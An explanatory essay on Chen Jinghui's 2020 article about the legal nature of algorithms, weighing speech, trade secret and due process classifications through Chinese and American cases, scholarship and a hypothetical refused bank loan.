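# Chen Jinghui on the legal nature of algorithms: speech, trade secret or due process

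## Chen's article and the question it asks

An algorithm is a set of instructions that turns an input into an output. Banks, online platforms and government offices use algorithms to make decisions that clerks or officials used to make, such as who gets a loan or which seller appears at the top of a search. When someone objects to the result, a court or regulator has to decide how to classify the algorithm, and existing law offers more than one answer. The Chinese legal philosopher Chen Jinghui (陈景辉) names three possible answers in the title of an article, 算法的法律性质：言论、商业秘密还是正当程序？ ("The Legal Nature of Algorithms: Speech, Trade Secret or Due Process?"), published in 比较法研究 (Comparative Law Studies), 2020, no. 2.

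Speech, trade secret and due process were legal terms before the question of algorithms' legal nature arose. Protected speech is expression that a constitutional guarantee of free speech shields from government regulation. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the public does not know and that its holder takes steps to keep confidential. Due process requires that a decision affecting someone's rights follow a fair procedure, typically with notice, reasons and a chance to contest it.

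Chen works in jurisprudence, the general theory of law, and was at the law school of Renmin University of China by 2024. For example, Chen (2024) argued in *法律解释中的"法律"* ("The Issue of Law in Legal Interpretation") that lawyers will not understand why legal interpretation is so contested as long as they study the "interpretation" and neglect the "legal".

Only the citation of Chen's 2020 article could be confirmed directly. The article's text and abstract were unavailable, so every claim about algorithms attributed to Chen here rests on two later papers that cite it. An Jincheng's *算法透明层次论* ("On the Layers of Algorithmic Transparency", 2023) cites page 131, and Huang Weiwen's *算法信任的法律性质* ("The Legal Nature of Trust in Algorithms", 2025) cites pages 129 to 132. It is unclear from these citations how Chen orders the argument, what method Chen uses, whether Chen separates kinds of algorithm or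 kinds of user, and which of the three answers Chen prefers.

### What a legal nature is

The legal nature (法律性质) of a thing is the legal category it falls under, which determines the rules that apply to it. For example, who may do what with a private letter depends on whether we treat it as a sheet of paper or as a text. The recipient owns the paper and may burn it, but the writer owns the text and may forbid its publication.

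Legal philosophers who ask about a thing's nature usually want more than a label. For Huang, the question asks for the thing's constitutive elements, the features that make it what it is, rather than the conditions it needs in order to exist. Nucleic acids and proteins are constitutive elements of life, for example, while sunlight, air and water are necessary conditions. The difference matters in practice because a legal regime can adjust its treatment of a necessary condition to the circumstances, as long as the regime as a whole provides for it. It can't do the same with a constitutive element, because the thing would cease to exist without it.

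Huang asks a question related to Chen's, what it is to trust an algorithm, and the argument shows roughly how such an inquiry proceeds. Huang concludes that trust is a relation between provider and user in which the user entrusts a task and the provider has to respond. It consists of the algorithm's ability to do the task, its intention to serve the user's goal, and the user's means of knowing about both. Huang rejects the view that trust is the user's feeling of confidence, because law regulates outward dealings between people, and a company could raise that feeling by hiding bad news, which the law ought to condemn. Huang also rejects the view that trusting an algorithm means trusting the rules that govern it, because good rules are at most a necessary condition of trust.

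The same test is useful on Chen's three candidates, whatever Chen concluded about them. Confidentiality is essential to a trade secret but not to an algorithm, since a programmer who publishes the code still has an algorithm but no longer has a secret. Only algorithms whose owners keep them confidential can therefore be trade secrets. Due process is a standard for decisions rather than a kind of thing. The title thus lists two statuses, speech and trade secret, that an algorithm's owner can plead to keep it closed, and one duty, due process, that an affected person can plead to have it explained. The classification matters because whoever wins that argument starts the argument over disclosure with the burden on the other side.

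Other scholars classify algorithms differently. Wang Defu (2021), in *论人工智能算法的法律属性与治理进路* ("On the Legal Attribute and Governance Approach of Artificial Intelligence Algorithms"), classes an AI algorithm as a special kind of technical solution to the problem of achieving intelligence, and derives its legal treatment from that. Intellectual property law can then allocate the new knowledge produced in designing the algorithm. Wang wants purpose-built rules for what intellectual property law does not cover, including the balance between investors and the public and the difficulty of supervising a hidden process. *The Legal Status and Regulating Pathway of Algorithms in Private Law* also treats algorithms as technical solutions. An algorithm that is novel, creative and practical can qualify for a patent, and one that does not qualify may still be protected as a trade secret. Even this modest classification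 does not settle whether algorithms should be disclosed, since a patent applicant has to publish the invention and the holder of a trade secret has to hide it.

One could also reject the question of what legal nature algorithms have. Ding Xiaodong (2022), in *On the Legal Regulation of Algorithms*, describes algorithms as decision-making mechanisms for human-machine interaction and holds that they are not value-neutral. But Ding also claims that an algorithm's attributes may vary with who uses it, on whom and in what field, and blames the failures of existing regulation on neglect of these settings. If that is right, algorithms have no single legal nature, and it is more sensible to classify particular applications, such as a credit model or a news feed. Zuo Yilu, in *算法与言论* ("Algorithms and Speech"), reports a similar division in the American debate, where most scholars ask whether an algorithm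 is a speaker and its output speech, while a newer, pragmatic approach starts from the interests of speakers and listeners.

The objection works well against anyone who wants one answer for every algorithm, but less well against the question itself. A judge in a case about a single credit model still has to decide whether its owner may keep it secret, and will need a legal category to do so.

### Two sources of the black box

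This matters mainly because people cannot see how algorithms reach their results. In *人工智能算法黑箱的法律规制* ("Legal Regulation of the AI Algorithmic Black Box"), a study centred on automated investment advice, Xu Feng (2019) uses "algorithmic black box" (算法黑箱) to mean that AI algorithms are neither public nor transparent. This definition covers both algorithms that someone keeps secret and algorithms whose technology is hard to follow.

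Secrecy can make even a simple system a black box. An recalls the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which an automatic anti-stall system played the central part. The pilots' manual had never mentioned the system. A few pages in the manual would have done much to inform pilots, without any advance in computer science. When only the owner's choice keeps a system secret, the law can order disclosure, and the dispute is about whether it should.

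An attributes the complexity of algorithms to machine learning, in which the volume of data exceeds what a person could compute, the model picks out features of the data in a partly random way, and some of the processing happens out of view. Complexity varies a great deal between models. Linear regression, which predicts a result by adding up a few weighted factors, relies on mathematics that Chinese pupils learn in upper secondary school. A simple decision tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions that anyone can follow. Engineers combine many such trees to get better predictions, and the combination soon becomes too complex for a person to work through by hand. A deep neural network passes the data through many layers of hidden calculation, and someone who read every line of code and every number in the network would still not see why it gave one answer and not another.

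A company may have both kinds at once if its model is too complex to read and its policy is to show the model to nobody. The two are then easy to confuse, which helps the company because it can give the difficulty of explaining the model as a reason for not trying.

### A refused loan

Suppose the owner of a small shop applies to a bank for a loan. The bank's model turns the owner's income, debts, repayment record and spending into a score. The bank refuses every applicant who scores below a certain line, and the shop owner receives one sentence saying that the application has failed. This illustration is not Chen's, though An also writes of a refused borrower, who cannot tell beforehand how the bank's algorithm will rate an applicant, learns nothing from the refusal, and so has no way to adjust and try again.

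If the algorithm is speech, the bank is in the strongest position. It can present the score as its opinion of how likely the shop owner is to repay, and it can resist any rule that would make it change that opinion or publish its reasoning. The regulator may still act, but it has to justify the rule to a court under a demanding standard. The shop owner can ask for an explanation but has little power to compel one. The argument comes from the United States, and it fits the loan imperfectly. *Algorithms and Speech (2013)* finds that the Supreme Court's reading of the First Amendment, the American guarantee of free speech, would cover many algorithm-based decisions, specifically those that involve substantive communication. A score that a rating company sells to lenders looks like communication, but one that never leaves the bank's computers and only causes a loan to be refused looks more like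 conduct. American courts have yet to settle even the easier case of algorithms that select online content, according to Vanderbilt Law's *Determining Free Speech Rules for AI Algorithms*.

Treating the algorithm as a trade secret gives it narrower protection that is easier to defend. The bank may withhold the code, the weights and the cut-off if they have commercial value and it actually guards them, and it may sue an employee who takes them to a competitor. The shop owner cannot demand the model. The regulator is in a much better position than under the speech theory, because an inspector under a duty of confidence can read the model without ending its secrecy. Xiao Jing and Peng Feirong (2024), in *算法商业秘密的秘密性认定标准研究* ("Standard for Determining the Secrecy of Algorithmic Trade Secrets"), point out that China's law already recognises algorithms as possible trade secrets, though they find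 some incompatibility between that secrecy and the rules on disclosure. They add that an algorithm's opacity and complexity make it harder to establish its secrecy in law. A bank with an unreadable model may therefore have some trouble proving what its secret is.

Due process starts from the bank's refusal rather than its model. The shop owner could demand to know that an algorithm had made the decision, to hear the reasons, and to dispute them, for instance by showing that the bank had recorded an old debt as unpaid. The bank would have to answer this applicant, which is much less than publishing its code. Xu regards non-disclosure as the rule and disclosure as the exception, and suggests that a short explanation might cover the algorithm's assumptions and limits, its logic, type and function, its designer, its risks and any major changes to it. A bank could supply most of that without helping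 a competitor. The regulator would check that notices went out, that the stated reasons were the ones that had affected the score, and that an appeal could change the result.

Due process is also difficult to apply here, because it developed as a restraint on public authority, and a bank is usually a private lender with no duty to lend to anyone. Anyone who wants to extend it to banks must argue that control over credit is a form of power that calls for similar restraint, or find a statute that imposes the duty directly. China enacted such a statute in 2021, the year after Chen's article. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law, as An summarises it, requires transparency in automated decisions that use personal information and lets individuals demand an explanation when a decision significantly affects their interests. An finds the wording too general to answer some of the key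 questions.

The three classifications apply to different parts of the same transaction. The speech argument is about the score, trade-secret law protects the code and the weights, and due process governs the refusal. As with the letter, more than one can be correct at once. A court could let the bank keep its code secret and still order it to give the shop owner reasons. The speech theory is the hardest to combine with the others, because it gives the bank an objection to the order itself.

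The bank can comply with such an order only if it has reasons to give. If its model is a linear regression, it can name the factor that lowered the shop owner's score most. If the model is a deep neural network, ending the secrecy doesn't make the model less complex, and the bank's own staff may not know why the score was low. Later scholars cite Chen's article on this point. An cites Chen for the view that algorithmic transparency, meaning the opening of an algorithm's code, logic or reasons to outsiders, is technically unachievable. Huang cites Chen for an approach that focuses on an algorithm's inputs and especially its outputs, rather than the process inside it.

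Under that approach, the regulator in the loan example would check that the bank held accurate figures for the shop owner and compare the model's refusals with the record of who repaid. It could do both without looking inside the model. The shop owner might learn that the bank had the right income on file and that the model is seldom wrong, but would still not know why this application failed.

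## Algorithms as speech and as trade secrets

According to Huang, Chen focuses on the outputs of algorithms. That focus would conflict with the speech theory, under which a regulator who orders a search engine to change an unfair ranking is telling the company what to say. Trade-secret law, by contrast, gives the company no defence against such an order. This contrast is an inference from Chen's approach, not Chen's own argument.

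### Rankings as opinions

A free speech defense is valuable to a technology company because courts consider it before almost anything else. Zuo, writing in 2018, cites the American scholar Frank Pasquale, who calls free speech a wild card because anyone who wants to regulate an algorithm must overcome the objection that it is speech before discussing whether the rule is a good one. Zuo follows three cases in American federal district courts, and the search company won each of them.

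The plaintiff in Search King v. Google (2003) was a small search and web-hosting company in Oklahoma that had started a business placing clients' advertisements and links on sites that ranked high in Google's results. Google scored sites from 1 to 10. In August 2002 Search King's score dropped to 4, after more than a year at 7, and Google removed the new business's score. Google admitted that it had acted deliberately, but the court found for Google because it regarded a score as an opinion about how significant a site is to a query. Treating the scores as opinion helped Google more than treating them only as speech would have, because Search King had argued that they were false. Under American law, an opinion on a matter of public concern keeps its full protection unless someone shows that it contains a false statement of fact.

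Zuo finds the judgment closer to an assertion than an argument. The court treated a search as a conversation. If a visitor asks where to eat roast duck in Beijing, the answer is the opinion of whoever gives it, and the court assumed that a list of links is also an opinion.

Later courts built on that assumption. Christopher Langdon, who ran two websites about official corruption in North Carolina, sued Google for refusing their advertisements and, he said, removing the sites from some search results. The court in Langdon v. Google (2007) held that an order to carry this material would force Google to speak. It also applied Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which shields online services from liability when they restrict material they find objectionable. Zuo objects that this gave Google a speaker's rights without the duties, whereas a newspaper is responsible for what it prints.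 In Zhang v. Baidu (2014), New York residents sued the Chinese search company Baidu for blocking certain content. The court compared Baidu's choices to a newspaper editor's and considered the difference in technology unimportant.

All these plaintiffs objected to the results, and no case was decided on whether the company had to explain how it produced them. The cases therefore help a company resist changing its results more than they help it resist disclosure.

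Stuart Benjamin's *Algorithms and Speech* gives the speech theory a firmer basis by starting from precedent rather than from a theory of what speech is. The Supreme Court already protects so many kinds of communication that it could not exclude algorithms on principle without major changes to its doctrine, and Benjamin thinks covering algorithms is too small an extension to justify those changes. Benjamin suggests that courts worried about this breadth could limit protection against laws that single out speakers without regulating what they say, and for editorial decisions that readers cannot notice and are not told about. The second limit bears directly on secret algorithms, because a company that hides how it ranks results also hides the judgment it claims to be expressing.

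The Supreme Court approached the question of whether algorithms are speech in Moody v. NetChoice (2024), a dispute over Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms moderate posts. It returned both cases to the lower courts without a final ruling on the laws, but the majority reasoned that a platform engages in expression when it selects and orders other people's posts according to its own content standards. The majority did not decide whether this applies to a feed whose algorithm responds only to users' behaviour. The laws also required platforms to explain their removals, and the Court told the lower courts to ask whether this duty unduly burdened expression, a test that some disclosure rules could pass.

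In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), a federal appeals court used the speech theory against a platform. A child had died after TikTok's algorithm recommended videos of a dangerous challenge. The court treated the recommendations as TikTok's own speech and therefore denied it the protection of Section 230. If other courts follow, companies will have to give up the combination that Zuo criticised.

### Speaker, speech and listener

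The opposing case starts with who holds the right to speech. Zuo cites Tim Wu as the leading sceptic. Wu's *Machine Speech* (2013) examines when, if ever, the First Amendment protects the outputs of automated reasoning. In a newspaper column, Wu argued that a programmer's right to write a program does not become the program's right, just as being able to walk and talk did not entitle Frankenstein's monster to vote.

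How much the source of speech matters depends on why the law protects speech. If the purpose is people's self-realisation, the protection does not cover machines, because they have no self to realise. If the purpose is to inform citizens who govern themselves, speech rights belong to those who can vote. The source is irrelevant only under the theory of a marketplace of ideas, in which truth emerges from competition between opinions.

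Defenders of the speech theory reply that the algorithm is a tool and its owner is the speaker. Zuo gives the example of an editor who publishes a fortnightly selection of the ten best articles on Beijing's air quality. The editor moves the selection to a website, then writes a program to choose the articles, and finally extends the program to every subject, which makes it a search engine. The printed selection was plainly speech, and it is hard to say at which step it stopped being speech. Zuo expects most people to hesitate when the program takes over the choosing, but notes that the program still contains the editor's standards, much as instructions to an assistant would.

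The comparison works for a program whose author wrote down the standards, but it is less convincing for a model that learned from data to rank articles by features nobody chose, because its ranking may not express any human judgment.

On balance, Zuo finds the sceptics more persuasive about the speaker and the companies more persuasive about speech. The companies' advantage comes from precedent. In Miami Herald v. Tornillo (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had attacked, because choosing what to print is part of a newspaper's speech. In 2011 it extended protection to video games, although a game is interactive and largely automatic. The sceptics rely mainly on ordinary usage. Zuo, citing *Machine Speech*, notes that people ask whether you saw the article in the *New York Times*, but nobody asks whether you saw Google's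 article.

Attempts to define speech have not settled whether algorithms qualify. Under one test, an act counts as speech if it is intended to convey a message that the audience is likely to understand. That would include a suicide bombing but might exclude a Jackson Pollock painting. Zuo therefore seriously considers asking instead whose interests the law should serve. If speakers come first, the law has little reason to protect algorithms, which may even compete with human speakers. If listeners come first, the law should protect any output of value to them, even useful words from a parrot.

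Hsu Ping-hua (2021), in *新興溝通科技與言論自由* ("Emerging Communication Technologies and Freedom of Speech"), argues that if free speech did not cover the output of new communication technologies, the state could suppress it at will and people would lose their right to receive it. But Hsu also cites Russian interference in American elections as evidence that such output can manipulate the people who receive it. Hsu treats whether search results are protected as a separate question from whether the algorithm behind them is. *Four Modes of Speech Protection for Algorithms*, a 2020 book chapter, goes further and identifies at least four largely unrelated forms of constitutional protection.

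Once the results are considered separately from the method, listeners' interests support both protection for the results and disclosure about the method. Someone who uses a search engine wants the government to leave the results alone, and also wants to know whether anyone paid to put a site at the top. Zuo does not choose between speakers' and listeners' interests, but a court that put listeners first would find it hard to accept free speech as a reason for a company to withhold that information.

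### The speech argument in China

The argument that algorithms are speech has almost no force in Chinese law. Article 35 of the constitution gives citizens freedom of speech, but Chinese courts cannot strike down a statute for violating it, so companies cannot use the argument in court as American companies do. Baidu won a case in New York on free speech grounds but could not have used the same defence in China. Zuo warns that companies may still use free speech rhetoric in politics and public debate, and asks whether other countries need to take up the American question.

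Chinese disputes have so far taken another form. When the *People's Daily* criticised news recommendation in 2017, the public argument was about whether algorithms are neutral. A company that calls its ranking a neutral calculation cannot easily also claim that it is the company's own opinion, protected as free speech. A commentary translated by CSIS, an American think tank, describes what it calls China's first algorithm recommendation case, in which the video company iQIYI sued ByteDance for copyright infringement. iQIYI alleged that ByteDance's app had recommended users' clips from a hit television drama to the public, and that ByteDance knew, or should have known, that the clips infringed iQIYI's rights.

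A Chinese company that wants to keep its algorithm closed is therefore much more likely to rely on trade secrecy.

### When an algorithm is a trade secret

China's market regulator sets out the current test in the State Administration for Market Regulation's *商业秘密保护规定* ("Trade Secret Protection Rules"), in force since 1 June 2026. The rules name algorithms, computer programs and code among the kinds of technical information that can qualify. They also spell out the three conditions in the definition of a trade secret:

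- **Secrecy.** At the time of the alleged infringement, people in the field do not generally know the information and cannot easily obtain it.
- **Commercial value.** The value may be actual or only potential, and even data from failed experiments can have it.
- **Protective measures.** The holder takes reasonable steps in proportion to the value of the secret, such as confidentiality agreements, encryption or restricted access.

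When an algorithm selects stories for a news app, millions of people see the stories but not the model's weights, so public use does not end the secrecy. The engineers may have started with published methods, but the rules allow someone to create a new secret by reworking public information. The company can easily show the algorithm's value if better recommendations keep users on the app. A careless company might fail the third condition, for example by letting every employee copy the code.

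Even when a company meets all three conditions, trade secret law protects its algorithm against theft and breach of confidence but does not give it a general right to keep the algorithm unknown. A competitor may develop the same algorithm independently, or learn it by taking apart a product it obtained openly. The rules do not make clear whether someone may also work out an online model's method by sending it thousands of queries and studying the answers.

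### Chinese law since 2020

The law has moved steadily in favour of algorithm owners since the year of Chen's article. The Supreme People's Court listed algorithms as technical information in a 2020 judicial interpretation, as Wu Lili and Zheng Tianyu (2026) point out in *人工智能（AI）创新的商业秘密保护* ("Trade Secret Protection for AI Innovation"). The 2026 rules were therefore not the first to cover algorithms explicitly, as Cheng (2026) reported in *Data, algorithms added to trade secret regulations*. They do add code to the list, and they replace provisions that dated from 1995, according to China IPR's *New Trade Secret Protection Rules in China* (2026). Their practical benefit is that an owner can complain to the regulator instead of going to court. The regulator can order the infringer to stop and impose a fine of up to 5 million yuan, though damages are not available this way, according to China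 IP Law Update's translation of the rules (2026).

Wu Lili and Zheng, of the law firm Han Kun, describe a Shenzhen case filed in 2021 as the first in China to protect an algorithm as a trade secret. An internet company sued a rival, whose development team overlapped with its own, over the recommendation algorithm in its app. The rival argued that the algorithm's models were all public. The Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court agreed but found that the way the company had selected, ordered and weighted them was a trade secret. The company had tested as many as ten thousand algorithms to find a combination whose parts did not interfere with one another. The Supreme People's Court published the case in early 2025 as a model for other courts.

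The reasoning suits modern software, which engineers mostly assemble from public parts. It also means that a company can publish a fairly informative description, including the names of all its models, and still keep a secret.

The Supreme People's Court went further in a case about a device that recognises which word a reader's fingertip is pointing to. The developer claimed its training code and a database of nearly a million labelled images as trade secrets. Its chief technology officer had left to found a competitor, and three core engineers followed. The competitor was supplying similar technology within two months of its founding, whereas the developer had taken a year and five months to develop its own. The competitor said it had built its version from open-source code. The court reversed the lower court's decision and held the competitor and the former employees jointly liable.

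Quan and colleagues discuss what appears to be the same ruling, and say it was the court's first to recognise training code and databases for deep learning as trade secrets. They date it 22 August 2025, whereas Wu Lili and Zheng give 25 December.

The case is important for how the developer proved copying. Lawyers usually do this by comparing two sets of source code, which is hard with deep-learning models. The court instead considered how closely the products matched in function and how implausibly fast the competitor had worked. Since the former employees had also had access to the secrets, the court required the competitor to prove where its technology came from. The competitor could not produce adequate records of its development or training data.

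The court thus relieved an owner of a difficulty that the black box had caused. A person harmed by an algorithm faces a similar difficulty, usually with less money and no inside knowledge of the industry. The ruling does not help that person, but its reasoning could, because it lets a court ask one side to explain when the outward evidence is suspicious and only that side holds the records.

A Beijing case shows the limit of trade secret protection. A company had collected 1,505 hours of Mandarin speech recordings, and another firm offered 200 hours of them as a free download. The trial court found a trade secret. The appeal court disagreed because the company had itself published a way to download those 200 hours on its website, but it still held the other firm liable for unfair competition. Because publication permanently destroys a trade secret, owners have good reason to resist orders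 to publish, but much less reason to resist an inspector who must keep the secret.

### Disclosure without publication

Under Article 15 of the 2026 rules, someone who lawfully discloses a trade secret to a state body to expose wrongdoing or protect the public interest generally does not infringe it. An engineer at a lender could therefore report a discriminatory model to the authorities. Article 21 forbids the regulator's officials to reveal secrets they learn during an investigation. Neither article requires a company to disclose anything or gives customers access to its secrets.

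Haochen Sun's *The Right to Know Social Media Algorithms* (2023) proposes a legal right in the United States to know how social media algorithms work. Makers of food and medicine there have to tell consumers about ingredients and side effects, while social media companies may keep their algorithms secret. The proposed right could override trade secrecy where democratic participation, public safety or social equality is at stake. Companies would have to make proportionate disclosures, and the legislature, regulators and courts would decide together how much disclosure is proportionate.

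Sun builds on the same shift from speakers to listeners that Zuo describes. Sun argues that American regulation has concentrated on letting speakers speak and should now do more for audiences, who cannot find reliable information if an algorithm they know nothing about decides what they see. On this argument, concern for listeners, which could justify protecting an algorithm's output, is also a reason to open up its workings.

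Under the proposal, a company can reveal the main factors in a ranking and keep the exact weights secret, which answers the claim that an algorithm must be either secret or public. How well this works depends on how "proportionate" is interpreted. An owner will object that even the main factors help competitors, and that users who know them will manipulate the ranking. In an article listed on the NYU Engelberg Center's *Trade Secret* page, Ignacio Cofone and Katherine Strandburg propose a test, based on the relation between a principal and an agent, for when a duty to disclose should arise despite such concerns. Sun's right fits social media better than the refused loan, because it rests on harm to the public, and a single refusal mainly harms one applicant.

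Chen's reported view that algorithmic transparency is technically unachievable would weaken Sun's case if it held for every algorithm. It is most plausible for deep neural networks, and even there it applies only to explaining why the model produced a particular output. A platform can usually say what it trained its model to maximise, such as time spent on the app, and what data it collected to do so. Much of what Sun's audiences need to know is this simpler information, which they lack only because the owner keeps it secret.

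### The algorithm as a technical solution

Patent law instead offers owners protection in exchange for disclosure. Cai Lin (2019), in *智能算法专利保护的制度探索* ("Exploring a System of Patent Protection for Intelligent Algorithms"), argues that copyright and trade-secret law leave only limited room to protect algorithms. Cai prefers patents because this exchange both rewards development and guards against the social risks of algorithmic power. This is an attractive answer to the black-box problem because it would give owners a commercial reason to disclose how their algorithms work.

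Owners may not accept the bargain, though. Wu Lili and Zheng observe that patents do not easily cover datasets or pure algorithms, while trade secret protection arises automatically. Rulings that make secrets easier to defend also make patents less attractive by comparison, so Chinese developments since 2020 probably work against the openness Cai hoped for.

Wang, who treats the algorithm as a technical solution, would supplement intellectual property law with three requirements: the algorithm should be understandable, the data trustworthy and the parameters interpretable. Wang wants these requirements to overcome the limits of existing tools such as algorithmic explanation and platform liability. Their advantage over a patent is that they cover the data and the parameters, where many harmful errors arise. An engineer might learn from a patent on the bank's credit model how to build a similar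 one, but the shop owner would still not learn that the bank had recorded an old debt as unpaid.

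## Due process, the black box and the dispute over transparency

Arguments from speech and trade secrecy favor an algorithm's owner, while due process protects the person subject to the decision by requiring notice, reasons and a chance to contest the result. In *人工智能系统的规制* ("The Regulation of AI Systems"), which appeared in Chinese translation in 2021, the German legal scholar Thomas Wischmeyer doubts that explanations given after a decision can make a system transparent enough. Wischmeyer wants the reasons to come with the decision so that both sides can exchange views. A later explanation may be a reconstruction, and by then the person may have lost the loan or begun serving a sentence.

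### State v. Loomis

The demand for transparency is strongest in criminal cases, where the state is acting and someone's liberty is at stake. Zhang Peizheng (2025), in *論刑事算法開示制度* ("On the Disclosure of Algorithms in Criminal Cases"), writes that investigators and forensic analysts now use algorithms to produce evidence, such as analyses of mixed DNA samples, and usually do not disclose these algorithms to the defence. Zhang proposes a special disclosure procedure.

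In State v. Loomis (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin had to weigh such a demand against a trade secret. Prosecutors had charged Eric Loomis over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The report for the sentencing judge included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending from a defendant's criminal file and an interview. The judge referred to the high scores and sentenced Loomis to six years in prison. The company behind COMPAS kept secret how the program weighed each factor.

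Loomis argued that a defendant has a right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check the accuracy of a secret formula. He also objected to the program's reliance on data about groups and to its use of gender. The court rejected all three arguments. Loomis could check his own answers and the public records behind the score, he could dispute the score itself, and the judge had other grounds for the sentence. But the court ruled that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. It also required written warnings in every report that contains a score. Judges must be told, for example, that the company does not disclose how it weighs the factors, and that some studies have questioned whether the program rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.

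The ruling let Loomis see the inputs and the resulting score, but not how the program calculated the score. This protects a defendant against a false entry, such as another person's conviction, but not against a factor that the program weighs too heavily. The warnings help little, since a judge who knows that the weights are secret still cannot tell how far to discount the score.

Shen Weiwei (2019), in *算法透明原则的迷思* ("The Myth of the Principle of Algorithmic Transparency"), draws a different lesson from the case. Shen says Loomis doubted whether the program had really applied its published rules to him, a doubt that transparency could not have removed. The judgment records nearly the opposite complaint, that he had no published rules to check. Shen's general point is still sound. A breath-alcohol tester with faultless code can give a wrong result if its probe is worn out or a police officer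 misuses it, so someone contesting a result needs both the rule and a record of what happened in their case.

### Public bodies and private companies

Loomis could invoke due process because a court was sentencing him. Even within government, due process is easier to satisfy for some algorithms than for others. Wang Bin (2023), in *自动化行政中算法的法律控制* ("Legal Control of Algorithms in Automated Administration"), separates algorithms that translate a legal rule into code from those that learn from data. An agency can explain a program that calculates fines from a fixed table, because the rule already exists in words. Wang Bin worries that the private designers of such programs may change the law while coding it. A model that learns from data is harder to explain, because there may be no written rule to compare it with. A 2024 article in 河北法学 (Hebei Law Science), *算法行政对正当程序原则的挑战与法律规制研究* ("Research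 on the Challenge of Algorithmic Administration to the Principle of Due Process"), identifies a more basic problem. When a machine issues the decision, both the agency and the person affected are absent from the process, so nobody is there to hold a hearing or speak at one.

Extending the transparency requirement to private companies needs a justification. Shen observes that the traditional principle of open government covers only public bodies and private ones with a partly public character, whereas the principle of algorithmic transparency covers public and private bodies alike. An argues that the power companies now have justifies this, because whoever controls the algorithms that score, rank and recommend people also controls, largely unnoticed, how society distributes its resources. This argument applies better to a large platform or a bank than to a small employer that uses purchased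 software to sort job applications.

The remedy may also have to differ between government agencies and companies. If an agency doesn't tell a person that an algorithm made a decision, An would let the person have it annulled for a serious procedural defect and insist that an official decide again. Annulment is often useless against a company because the harm has already happened, so An would instead treat the failure to disclose as a missing product warning. The company would then be liable without proof of fault and could face punitive damages if it knew of the danger.

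That would help a driver who crashed because the manufacturer had not explained an automatic braking mode. It would do little for the shop owner who was refused a loan and wants the bank to reconsider. The shop owner would have to rely on Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law.

### Chen on inputs and outputs

A right to reasons is of little use if nobody can find the reasons, so two views that later scholars attribute to Chen matter here. An cites Chen for the claim that transparency is technically unachievable. Huang cites Chen for the view that an algorithm should be judged by its inputs and outputs. On this view, if both are legitimate, the algorithm counts as trustworthy, whether or not anyone understands the process. Huang compares this approach to statistics, in that one estimates how likely a proper result is and accepts the algorithm once the probability passes a threshold.

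Both citations are footnotes without a quotation, so neither shows how firmly Chen holds the view. Each also serves its author's argument, since An needs an opponent who denies that transparency is possible and Huang needs one who reduces trust to results. Chen's title, however, does not mention trust.

The two readings are compatible, and the page An cites is within the range Huang cites. Someone who thinks nobody can follow the process has good reason to judge it by what goes in and what comes out. But the approach does not depend on that belief, since a regulator might also prefer to check results because it is cheaper or leaves trade secrets alone. Chen therefore loses one reason for the approach if An is right that engineers can open the black box, but the approach itself fails if Huang is right that good results are not enough.

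Together, the two reported views suggest that the law could not sensibly order a company to reveal a process that nobody can follow, but could still hold the company answerable for the results. A bank with a pattern of wrongful refusals, for example, could not excuse itself by saying that nobody understands its model. The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, adopted a similar rule in 2017. Under its list of principles, which Shen reproduces, institutions are responsible for their algorithms' decisions even when they cannot explain them.

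Some transparency would still be needed even then. The definition Shen uses covers input data and output results as well as source code, and an outsider cannot check inputs and outputs that a company does not disclose.

### How far engineers can open the black box

An replies, first, that many models are transparent by design. An's three tests of transparency are whether an outsider can easily follow how the model works, whether someone can explain each of its parts, and whether a person could work through the whole calculation. A model may pass one test and fail another. The nearest-neighbour method, which puts a new case in the same class as most of the past cases closest to it, is easy to follow because people classify things in a similar way. K-means clustering, which sorts data into groups around central points, is also clear in principle, but it picks its starting points at random and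 nobody can give a reason for them.

For models that are not transparent by design, An relies on explainable AI, a set of techniques for showing why a model produced a given output. Engineers can map which features an image-recognition network detected. They can also build a simple model that imitates part of a complex one, then explain the simple one. Or they can change one of an applicant's figures slightly and run the model again to see whether that figure caused the refusal. The shop owner might then learn that the bank would have approved the loan if the old debt had not been on the record.

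An concludes that the claim of technical impossibility is plainly untenable. This is right for simple models, which An says, without giving figures, are used far more widely than black-box ones. The case for explaining complex models afterwards is weaker. A model built to imitate the original only approximates it, and may give the wrong reason for a particular refusal. Changing an applicant's figures to see whether the decision changes is more dependable because it uses the bank's actual model. But this method uses only inputs and outputs, so the model stays closed. Chen, as Huang reads the article, could therefore accept the technique that would help a refused borrower most.

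Recent work on large language models also suggests that An was too optimistic about the most complex systems. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic have identified features, which are internal patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, in the company's own language models. They have also traced some of the steps between a question and the model's answer, but they acknowledge that these accounts are incomplete.

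Anthropic owns its models and has full access to them, so secrecy cannot be why they are hard to explain. If its own researchers cannot explain a large model completely, a court could hardly order a bank to do so. But partial explanations are possible and improving, which is evidence against the claim that transparency is simply unachievable. Credit models are also usually much smaller than language models, and a credit applicant needs only the reasons for one decision, not a full account of how the model works.

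Shen raises difficulties that better techniques would not remove. Judges and ordinary users may not understand what a company discloses. A company can also bury the important facts in irrelevant material, as some firms do to frustrate auditors. Many learning models change continually, so a description is out of date as soon as it appears. An answers that researchers can now explain some models that keep learning, by working out the goals and patterns behind their behaviour. A simpler remedy for someone contesting a refusal would be a duty to keep a copy of the model as it stood on the day of the refusal.

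Huang rejects the approach attributed to Chen but accepts that nobody can remove the black box completely. Chen's two critics therefore disagree about the technology, and for the largest models the evidence so far supports Huang's view.

### Whether a good result is enough

Huang objects that trust is a normative relation, whereas a forecast from past results is only a fact. Huang's example is the self-driving car, which people still distrust even if it is far safer than a human driver. The example is weak support, because public unease about a safe car looks like a lack of confidence, and Huang argues elsewhere in the same article that trust in the legal sense is not a feeling of confidence.

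Huang's other, better argument is that an algorithm may produce acceptable results while serving an improper aim, which a record of good results would not reveal. Suppose the bank's model predicts repayment accurately, but the bank designed it to steer shopkeepers towards larger loans than they need. Most of them repay, so the results look excellent by that measure. Huang admits that the aim does not always matter. A customer who sorts sellers by price, for example, does not care why the cheapest one is cheap. The aim matters more when the customer depends on the provider's judgement and cannot easily check it.

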